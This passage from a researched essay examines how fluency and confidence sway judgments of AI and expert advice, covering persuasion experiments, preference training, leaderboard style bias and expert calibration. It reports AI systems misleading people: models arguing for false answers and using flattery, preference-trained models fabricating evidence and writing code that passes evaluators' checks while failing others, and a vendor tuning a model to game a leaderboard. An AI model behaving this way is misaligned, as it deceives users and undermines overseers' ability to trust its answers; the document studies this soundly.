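A good record helped GPT-5 but made no clear difference for human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that many of these advisers knew too little to explain even the right answers well. Even when defending the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. A listener who hears such an argument may attribute the adviser's earlier successes to luck.

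The same experiment offers some evidence that a convincing case is a weaker sign that a claim is true when it comes from AI. In the final conversation, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when defending the truth and 33% when defending a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. Its smaller gap would be expected if it can argue almost equally well for anything, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

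Jones and colleagues did not vary the assistants' style separately from their arguments. Conversations gave participants reasons and replies to their objections, as well as more fluent text. GPT-5 wrote messages about four times as long as those of human advisers and used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% of theirs. Any of these differences could have made it more persuasive.

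The researchers also looked for tactics associated with success. In conversations where the assistant and participant disagreed, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high if the assistant's opening message contained flattery. This is a correlation, and flattery can't be essential, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

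In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, students who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were not. Price and Stone had found that people who enjoy thinking seemed to prefer the overconfident stock adviser. The tasks may explain the difference, since Jones and colleagues' students had an argument to examine for flaws and Price and Stone's had only a list of probabilities.

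Unlike ordinary chatbots, these assistants had instructions to defend a particular answer, even a false one. Participants also earned nothing for being right, so they may have taken less care than they would with a decision of their own.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

An AI answer can also affect whether people answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got them right, but all three failed on the hardest one.)

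In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no access to AI and 6% when they did. In the second, which used answers the model had produced earlier, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Answering would therefore earn them money on average only if they were more likely to be right than wrong.

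| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined: payment rule stated once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Declined: reminder with every question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Declined: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Right: payment rule stated once | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Right: reminder with every question | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Right: AI answer shown automatically | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

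Access to AI reduced both the number of right answers and the number of blanks, so some participants must have given up an answer that they knew or would have guessed correctly. Participants with AI were also much more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants gave an average rating of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Payment made people consult the AI less often. When a reminder appeared with every question, for example, paid participants consulted it 4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. Payment also raised the share of right answers among people with AI in all three experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but they found no sign of this. Payment had a modest effect on declining, and only in some comparisons, while AI had a large effect whether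 or not participants were paid.

Most of the harm remained even when participants were paid. In the experiment with reminders, the payment rule meant that paid participants' answers would have cost them about 3 cents each on average without AI and about 36 cents with it, so they would have done far better to leave every question blank.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model got wrong so that following its advice could not count as sensible delegation. But participants had no way of knowing how bad the advice was. If AI had usually given them correct answers before, they had some reason to expect the same here. The experiments show how much harm misplaced trust can do, but not that the trust was unreasonable. They also did not test whether an assistant that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much.

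The role of fluency is also inferred, because every participant with AI could see a model's answer, but none saw the same answer in hesitant wording or from a human adviser. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may cut short the doubts that would otherwise make people pause. They also acknowledge that people may trust AI, or feel that answering is less risky when they can repeat a suggestion.

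Advice from AI can make people more confident even on a task with no single right answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. Their second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice from a language model or not, and receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but didn't notice that the researchers had removed a key step from it, which suggests that a long, orderly list can look complete when it isn't.

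### When people discount AI advice

People do not accept everything an AI system tells them. In one of Colombatto and Fleming's experiments, 52 participants looked for a striped pattern, saw another person's or an algorithm's choice and could then change their own. When the adviser disagreed, they changed their choice only 29.5% of the time, although more often for the algorithm than for the person. The usual tendency to favour one's own opinion limited the influence of both advisers.

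This caution can do harm. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, which used one-line hints, participants without feedback rejected 75% of the correct hints that contradicted their first answer. Their caution was understandable, because the hints gave no reasons to examine and they had no evidence that the assistant was reliable, but it led them to miss many right answers.

Visible mistakes also reduce an AI system's influence. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 74% of people in comparable first conversations, before they knew anything about its accuracy. In the final conversation, it persuaded 90% of people who had seen it succeed four times and 55% of those who had seen it fail twice. Jones and colleagues cite older research on "algorithm aversion", in which people relied on computers less than they should have, and other research in which people relied on them too much.

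Surveys suggest that many people use AI despite doubts about it. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but less than half were willing to trust it. They also warn that some users reject accurate answers because they can't verify them. In medicine and law, users are more likely to look for a second opinion.

People who doubt AI in general do not necessarily check a particular answer. Jaidka and Cai describe a study that tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults. When a search page showed an AI-written summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in only 1% of visits. Some may have had no need to check, and others may have ignored the summary, but very few used the sources to find out whether it was right.

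## Does training on human approval make AI answers sound better than they are?

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developer then usually trains it to give answers that people prefer. If a confident tone or a tidy layout sways those people, the training will make the model use these features more, even when its answers get no better. Experiments have found this in older and mostly small models. The current size of the effect is harder to estimate, partly because developers also train models on problems with checkable answers.

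### How approval becomes a training target

*Preference training* usually has three steps:

1. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. A *reward model* learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The second step saves money, because training requires scores for far more answers than people could read. The scores usually follow a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

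chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives the better-scoring answer a 73% chance.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is right, whether people approve of it and whether the reward model predicts that they will. Developers want right answers, but the training increases the approval that the reward model predicts. The reward model learns from raters' choices without their reasons, so if raters often choose answers for their tone, it will give answers in that tone higher scores.

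Suppose raters compare an assured wrong answer with a hedged right one. They spot the error 20% of the time and then choose the right answer. Otherwise they choose the more assured answer 65% of the time. The wrong answer therefore wins

0.8 × 0.65 = 52%

of comparisons, and an accurate reward model will score it about 0.08 higher than the right one. The right answer would win only if raters spotted the error more than 23% of the time.

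Training can magnify this small lead. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. With the standard penalty, optimal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(lead in score / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05, a lead of 0.08 multiplies the odds by about 5. A model that used to give the two answers equally often would then give the wrong one 83% of the time.

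These raters also reward accuracy. When both answers sound equally confident, they prefer the right one 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), so a model scores best by being both right and confident. But when it can't find the right answer, it can still raise its score by sounding confident. Its tone then no longer helps users tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Raters miss more errors in assertive answers

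The example assumes a fixed chance of spotting an error, but real raters seem to spot fewer errors when an answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. The tasks included summarising news articles and explaining how to do things. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, a second rated their quality and a third rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers also checked some answers themselves.

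The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in the models' ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers apparently took caution as a sign of error, although in this setting it was associated with accuracy.

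Hosking and colleagues also examined which kinds of error lowered an answer's overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while factual errors mattered much less. Factual errors take more work to notice than refusals do.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. Raters may also perceive good answers as more assertive, so this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had undergone extensive preference training, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. This is even weaker evidence about the effect of training, because the two models differed in many other ways and Cohere had also used preference scores to train Command. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. The comparison suggests, though, that a model can earn good ratings without sounding as assertive.

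### Why chatbots seldom hedge

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic 284 multiple-choice questions in 2023. When given only the question, the models expressed certainty or doubt in about 5% of their answers. When told to explain their reasoning or state how certain they were, they expressed certainty in 20% of answers and hedged in 14%.

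Answers phrased with certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording was therefore some indication of accuracy, but nearly half of the answers phrased with certainty were wrong.

Zhou and colleagues traced part of this pattern to preference training by comparing versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after it. The earlier versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the later ones did the reverse.

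The researchers also used a public reward model to score different openings to answers about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings that claimed certainty averaged 0.82, and hedged openings, such as "I think it's", averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings gives a predicted probability of more than 99% that a rater would choose the plain one.

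The human choices used to train that reward model showed a much weaker bias. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters seem to have disliked hedging without favouring explicit claims of certainty. The test may have exaggerated the reward model's preference, because its openings contained no answer and were therefore unusual input.

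A bias against hedging is enough to make a model sound confident, because people read confidence into plain answers, which express neither certainty nor doubt. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed certainty.

Raters who can't check an answer may be right to avoid the hedged one, since hedged answers were less accurate in Zhou and colleagues' test. But training on those choices can remove the hedges and leave the errors, so that raters can no longer use hedging to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

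Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on raters' choices. Zhou and colleagues expect biased choices to be a problem with these methods too.

### More approval without more correct answers

Wen and colleagues tested the whole process by having people judge a model's answers from before and after its preference training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

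The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from a public chatbot leaderboard. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they imitated the students' checking habits by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| | Reading, similar arguments | Reading, leaderboard votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
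| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The training barely increased the share of correct answers in any of the three cases. After the first kind of training, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They were not careless, since they earned more for correct judgments and, in the reading task, used the full three minutes both before and after the training.

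Besides sounding more confident, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers in the reading task. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running a few simple tests, which these programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The training had improved whatever made evaluators approve an answer, including features unrelated to polish.

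The models were small by 2024 standards, and the evaluators had little time. Current models make fewer mistakes, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often their answers mislead people. But the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few answers by eye could be misled as the evaluators were.

### Training on answers that can be checked

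Wen and colleagues also trained the models on correctness, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Both became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had after preference training. The reading model's explanations were often unconvincing because the training did not reward persuasion, and many evaluators said they were unsure. The results suggest that the imperfect reward had caused most of the earlier problem.

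Developers now widely train models on mathematics and programming tasks where a computer can check the result. This removes the reward for persuading a human rater, but it doesn't necessarily train a model to say when it is unsure. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

A developer can correct this by also asking the model for its confidence and subtracting a Brier penalty from its reward. For any given answer, the model then does best by stating its true chance of being right, for the same reason that the cautious stock adviser scored better than the confident one.

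Both methods require a known right answer. Many requests, such as those for advice on a difficult conversation, don't have one, so developers still depend on someone's judgment of which response is better.

### Separating style from substance on a leaderboard

A public leaderboard shows how much presentation can affect such judgments. Users of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena until early 2026) see two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected more than 82 million votes. It converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a popular style can raise a model's rating just as it can raise a reward model's score.

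In 2024, the research group LMSYS, which then ran the leaderboard, introduced a correction called *style control*. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how it works. The calculation estimates a rating for each model and, at the same time, the effect of four features of the answers: length and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For two models with ratings a and b, the chance that the first wins becomes

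1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + effect of style differences))

The correction measures the difference in length relative to the combined length of both answers. A 520-word answer is therefore only slightly longer than a 500-word one, but a 40-word answer is much longer than a 20-word one. (The real calculation counts tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If each coefficient measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference, as is usual, an answer longer than its rival by one standard deviation would win about 56% of votes between equally rated models. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

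Controlling for style changed some models' ranks a lot. The table shows their ranks before and after, for all questions and for hard ones.

| Model | All questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

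Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, ranked alongside much larger ones partly because of how they presented their answers. The leading model kept its place after the ranking was adjusted for style, so style doesn't explain every high rating.

Correcting for style may also remove credit that a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. A numbered list can likewise make instructions easier to follow, though no more likely to be correct. A single vote combines usefulness, accuracy and appearance, and a statistical correction can't fully separate them. LMSYS proposed experiments that would vary style at random to measure its effect properly.

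The original correction also left out tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* noted that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and added the number of emojis and the positivity of the wording to the features being corrected for. Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may go with better answers. Neither version directly measures how sure an answer sounds, which is what worried Hosking and colleagues.

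Arena's *FAQ* now includes style control in its explanation of the rankings, but the correction doesn't suit every kind of question equally well. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard for AI search tools went back to uncorrected ratings by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

Substance seems to matter more than style to most users. In a draft paper on demand for language models, the economist Caoui attributes 61% of the average user's welfare gain to improvements in model intelligence. For coding, the share is 71%. Some of the rest may come from factors other than style.

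### The dispute over Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a version of it reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users assumed they could download this version, but soon noticed that the public one lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style.

Meta's launch announcement credited Llama 4's LMArena rating to "an experimental chat version". LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, but Meta had not pointed out that the result did not apply to the freely available model.

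LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the experimental version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. According to the newsletter AiNews, the public version did worse in LMArena's testing than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

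The drop suggests that tuning a model for voters can raise its rating well above its public version's. But it doesn't measure the effect of style alone, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*.

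A company can also select for approval without further training, by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best score. In a passage Willison quotes, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that only a few companies were testing multiple versions this way. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions and chance shifts each rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The best of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average. If the versions differ in style, the company will also tend to pick the one whose style voters like most.

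Arena still lets companies test unreleased models under codenames. Since September 2025, it has labeled such a model's score "preliminary" after release until enough new votes come in.

Arena has also begun to rank models on more than votes. A leaderboard launched in June 2026 tracks AI agents on real tasks and records signals such as how often users download the resulting files or have to correct the agent. Another, from October 2026, counts failures such as unauthorised actions and "deceptive completion", which presumably means reporting unfinished work as done. These measures depend less on how an answer reads, but users may still download a file that only looks right.

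## What makes judges rely less on these cues?

Zonca and colleagues' participants still gave confidence too much weight when they were told how overconfident an adviser was. Other remedies hide the cue, change how people interpret a claim when they first encounter it, or give them a better cue.

### Auditions behind a screen

In a blind audition, a screen hides the player from the jurors, who know each player only by a number. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) describes the screens American orchestras use as heavy cloth that lets sound through, or something like a large room divider. Some orchestras roll out a carpet so that footsteps don't reveal the player's sex. Where there is no carpet, the personnel manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes and make the footsteps himself.

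The screen hides everything jurors could have seen, including the movements that helped people pick competition winners from silent video. Jurors therefore don't have to notice or resist their own bias.

Goldin and Rouse collected the audition records of eight major orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians and 588 rounds. Compared with men, women did slightly worse in fully blind auditions than in others. Goldin and Rouse suspected that screens had attracted more women with weaker qualifications, so they compared the results of musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The table shows how often these musicians got through. It leaves out preliminary rounds that led to a semifinal, because only three of those were held without a screen.

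| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Whole audition | 2.7% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Goldin and Rouse concluded that the screen raised women's chances of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%, and their chances of winning a final severalfold. Retellings often left out that the 50% figure applied only to certain preliminary rounds. *Junk science*, a Reason article critical of the study, describes the study's main finding as a 50% increase in women's odds in blind auditions generally.

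The statistician Andrew Gelman complained he could not work out where the 50% came from, according to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019). Goldin replied that it came from cases involving the same people. That fits the first row of the table, where 28.6% is 1.48 times 19.3%.

The larger problem is the small number of cases. The figures for women in finals come from four successes in 17 attempts with a screen and two in 23 without. After adjusting for differences such as the year and the instrument, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen helped women relative to men by 11 percentage points in preliminaries and 33 in finals, and hurt them by 24 in semifinals. All three estimates are between 1.6 and 1.9 times their standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance.

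For the audition as a whole, the estimated benefit was about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from roughly −1.4 to 3.6. Since these women won fewer than 3% of their auditions, the true effect could be anything from a serious disadvantage to more than a doubling of their chances. *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* concludes that the study contains no statistically significant evidence that screens helped women. The estimate is also too imprecise to show that screens made no difference. Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019) points out that the original abstract mentioned the large standard errors and the one persistent result in the opposite direction, but not the 50%.

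A newer study from France suggests why an average for all women may be hard to interpret. In *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024) analysed records of 1,339 performances, one per musician, from 13 orchestras between 2001 and 2021. All the performances came from rounds that followed a blind round, so every candidate had already advanced without the jury seeing them. The published coefficients imply the following odds of a woman passing the round, relative to a man's.

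| Share of women among the instrument's players | Screen | No screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Juries who could see the players favoured whichever sex usually plays the instrument. When a screen hid the players, the less usual sex did better, perhaps because only the best of them had persisted with an instrument that people thought unsuitable for them. If American juries behaved the same way, an average over all instruments would hide much of their bias. Parodi and colleagues assume that a jury picks the better player when it can't see the candidates. This seems reasonable, but they could not check it.

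Screens may also reduce bias related to ethnicity. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, report that American orchestras hired more Asian musicians after introducing blind auditions.

Orchestras often remove the screen before the final round. In Goldin and Rouse's sample, 84% of preliminary rounds were blind but only 17% of finals. A jury can then favour a familiar type of player when the remaining candidates are hardest to tell apart by ear. Hiding a cue also removes any valid information it carried, so a screen suits a job in which the sound is what matters.

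Fluent wording is much harder to hide, because readers have to read the wording to get an answer's content. An editor or a program could rewrite every answer in the same plain style before anyone judged it, but that would also remove useful differences in tone, such as hedges that match an AI model's own confidence. Where a cue is part of the message, it may be more practical to change how people interpret the cue than to remove it.

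### Warnings and attention to accuracy

Warnings can weaken the illusory truth effect, according to the evidence reviewed in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025). In one study, the effect shrank substantially when researchers warned participants that many of the statements they had read were false. In another, participants who learned that all the earlier statements were false began to treat ease of processing as a sign of falsehood. Labelling headlines as disputed by fact-checkers did not fully remove the effect.

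These warnings told people how to regard what they had read. Bell and colleagues tested whether people would draw the conclusion themselves if most of the statements came from an obviously biased source. In their first experiment, 527 participants read 60 claims about products with invented brand names. Each claim was labeled as coming from an advertisement or a scientific study, or had no label. For half of the participants, 60% of the claims were labeled as advertising and 20% as coming from studies. For the other half, these proportions were reversed.

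Participants then did some arithmetic and rated the truth of 120 claims, half of which they had already read. They rated the repeated claims as truer than the new ones, and the amount of advertising made no difference. In earlier research by the same group, participants who had seen mostly advertising guessed "advertising" more often when they had to guess where a claim came from, which suggests that people register such proportions. But they apparently didn't use this knowledge when judging truth.

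In the second experiment, participants instead had to judge whether each claim was true when they first read it. Afterwards, they rated new and repeated claims as equally true, with both high and low amounts of advertising.

The brands were fictional, so participants had no knowledge of them to draw on. Judging a claim when first reading it seems to reduce the later effect of familiarity, even when the reader knows nothing about the subject. But because the brands were fictional, the experiment can't show that the instruction made anyone better at telling true claims from false ones. A patient who questions each claim on a surgeon's website may be less swayed by seeing it again, but still won't know whether it is correct.

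Timing also limits this remedy, because people encounter most claims while doing something else and may have seen a claim several times before it matters to them. Instructions work less reliably on some other cues, such as the poor audio in Brown and colleagues' simulated court.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

An organisation that depends on expert estimates can test the experts first. Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to do this in 1988, now known as the *classical model*, which Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*. Experts answer both *target questions*, which are the ones the organisation needs answered, and *calibration questions*, also called seed questions, from the same field. The analysts already know the answers to the calibration questions or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.

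For each quantity, experts usually give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The analysts then calculate two scores:

- *Statistical accuracy* is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
- *Information* measures how narrow the ranges are compared with the whole span of plausible values.

The analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, but give no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. They choose the cut-off that gives the combined estimates the best score on the calibration questions.

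In an invented example, two engineers, Carol and Dan, answer ten calibration questions. Carol's 90% ranges each cover half of the plausible span, and one of the ten true values falls outside them, as it should on average. Dan's ranges cover only a fifth of the span, but four true values fall outside. A well-calibrated expert would have at least one miss 65% of the time and at least four misses 1.3% of the time. If each range sits in the middle of the span and covers a share f of it, the information score is

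0.9 × ln(0.9 / f) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / (1 − f)).

| | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 0.65 | 0.013 |
| Information | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| Weight | 94% | 6% |

(The full statistical accuracy score also checks how many true values fall on each side of the middle estimate.)

Suppose the target question is whether a part will wear out within a year. Carol puts the chance at 20% and Dan at 2%. Equal weights would give 11%, while these weights give 19%. With a cut-off of 0.05, Dan's estimate would get no weight and the answer would be 20%.

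Dan's narrow ranges convey confidence, as a sure tone does, so someone using the confidence heuristic would probably prefer him. The classical model rewards narrow ranges only if they usually contain the truth. Information scores typically differ between experts by a factor of about three, while statistical accuracy can differ by a factor of thousands or more, so an expert can't make up for frequent misses by giving narrow ranges. As with the Brier score, experts do best in the long run by stating what they believe.

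Well-qualified experts often do badly on these tests. Colson and Cooke found that, in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of 320 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. About a third scored below 0.0001, which would take seven misses out of ten by the simple count in the example.

### Reputation among other experts

Asking experts which of their colleagues are best would take less time than testing them. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tried this in six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and each other to do on a set of factual questions. They then answered between five and ten questions privately, discussed the group's answers and answered again.

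Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. People's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94. In some workshops, most participants didn't know each other and had only heard introductions of about a minute each. Their ratings also rose with a person's years of experience, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84.

These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between rated expertise and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 in the first round of answers and from −0.12 to 0.47 after discussion. A positive correlation means that the better-regarded experts tended to be closer to the truth, but none of the correlations was statistically significant.

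Burgman and colleagues conclude that status can't identify the most accurate people. That is right for choosing one expert from a group, but status may still be weakly related to accuracy. In the second round, better-regarded experts tended to be more accurate in five of the six workshops, and the correlation averaged about 0.2. Each group had only 13 to 25 people, so the workshops could easily have missed a weak relationship. Even so, status is at best a far less valid cue than the experts themselves assumed.

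Other studies of expert estimates found similar results. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, which had 76 participants answer questions about the Great Barrier Reef, found no clear difference in performance by title, age or employer. Participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, where participants predicted whether published research findings would replicate, neither education nor publications were related to accuracy, but the more accurate participants were more likely to say that a claim lay outside their expertise.

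The workshops also suggest that averaging the answers people give after a discussion is an easier remedy than testing. Accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops, and the average of the group's second answers was usually at least as accurate as the answers of its best-regarded member. A group can use this method without knowing who its best members are, but it relies on people answering privately after they talk, so that a dominant speaker can't decide the group's answer.

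### Do the weights work on new questions?

Performance weights can look better than they are because analysts choose the weights that do best on the calibration questions, so the combined estimate will tend to score well on those same questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to an early comparison of 45 studies, and adds that the comparison used the classical model's own scores to pick the best method.

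A study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes shows the potential gain from weighting experts by performance. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions, and their statistical accuracy ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. Weighting them equally gave a combined score of 0.044, while weighting them by performance gave 0.928 and put all the weight on two experts. The 0.928 is inflated because it was calculated from the same questions used to set the weights. The two methods gave similar middle estimates for the target questions, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider.

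In a fairer test, analysts hold back some calibration questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and check how well the weighted estimates do on the held-back questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* applied this test to the 33 newer studies. In 32 of them, performance weights had beaten equal weights when no questions were held back. Cooke writes in Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* that he and Colson have now shown that the weights are also valid on held-back questions. But these are still calibration questions, and they usually resemble the questions used to set the weights more closely than the target questions do. Researchers can rarely check the answers to the target questions.

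Some of the benefit may not require scoring. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared ways of reaching a single best estimate, using data from 530 experts. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights improved on combining their middle estimates by 46%. Weighting experts by their performance raised the improvement to 65%. So most of the gain came from asking experts how uncertain they were and using the answer.

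Luck can also affect the results of short tests. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten questions are too few to establish whether an expert is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. But many experts in Colson and Cooke's data did so badly that ten questions were enough to show they were poorly calibrated. Short tests can therefore identify people who are extremely overconfident, but can't reliably rank the rest.

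Analysts learn less about an expert from related questions than from the same number of independent ones. If ten questions all depend on next year's rainfall, one wet year could make a good expert miss most of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

### Expert judgment in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Some steps may rest on measurements and others on expert judgment, such as an estimate of how likely a safeguard is to fail. Reviewers of such an estimate are in much the same position as Goldman's novice. They see an expert's title and a precise figure but may have no way to check the figure.

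Colson and Cooke report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented its use of expert judgment in 1975 and found large differences between experts. Specialists in nuclear safety later developed many of the methods for testing and combining expert estimates. A safety case for an AI system could use the same methods and report the experts' scores alongside their estimates.

Suitable questions are hard to find. Colson and Cooke say that calibration questions should relate closely to the target. General-knowledge questions don't work, because experts do no better on them than other people, and their results don't predict performance in their own field. In the study of research findings, even a quiz on statistics and research methods did not convincingly predict how accurate participants would be. A new kind of AI system may have no earlier failures that resemble the one in question,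 so a good score might come from questions that call for a different skill. Colson and Cooke also note that nobody may be expert at predicting an outcome that depends heavily on behaviour.

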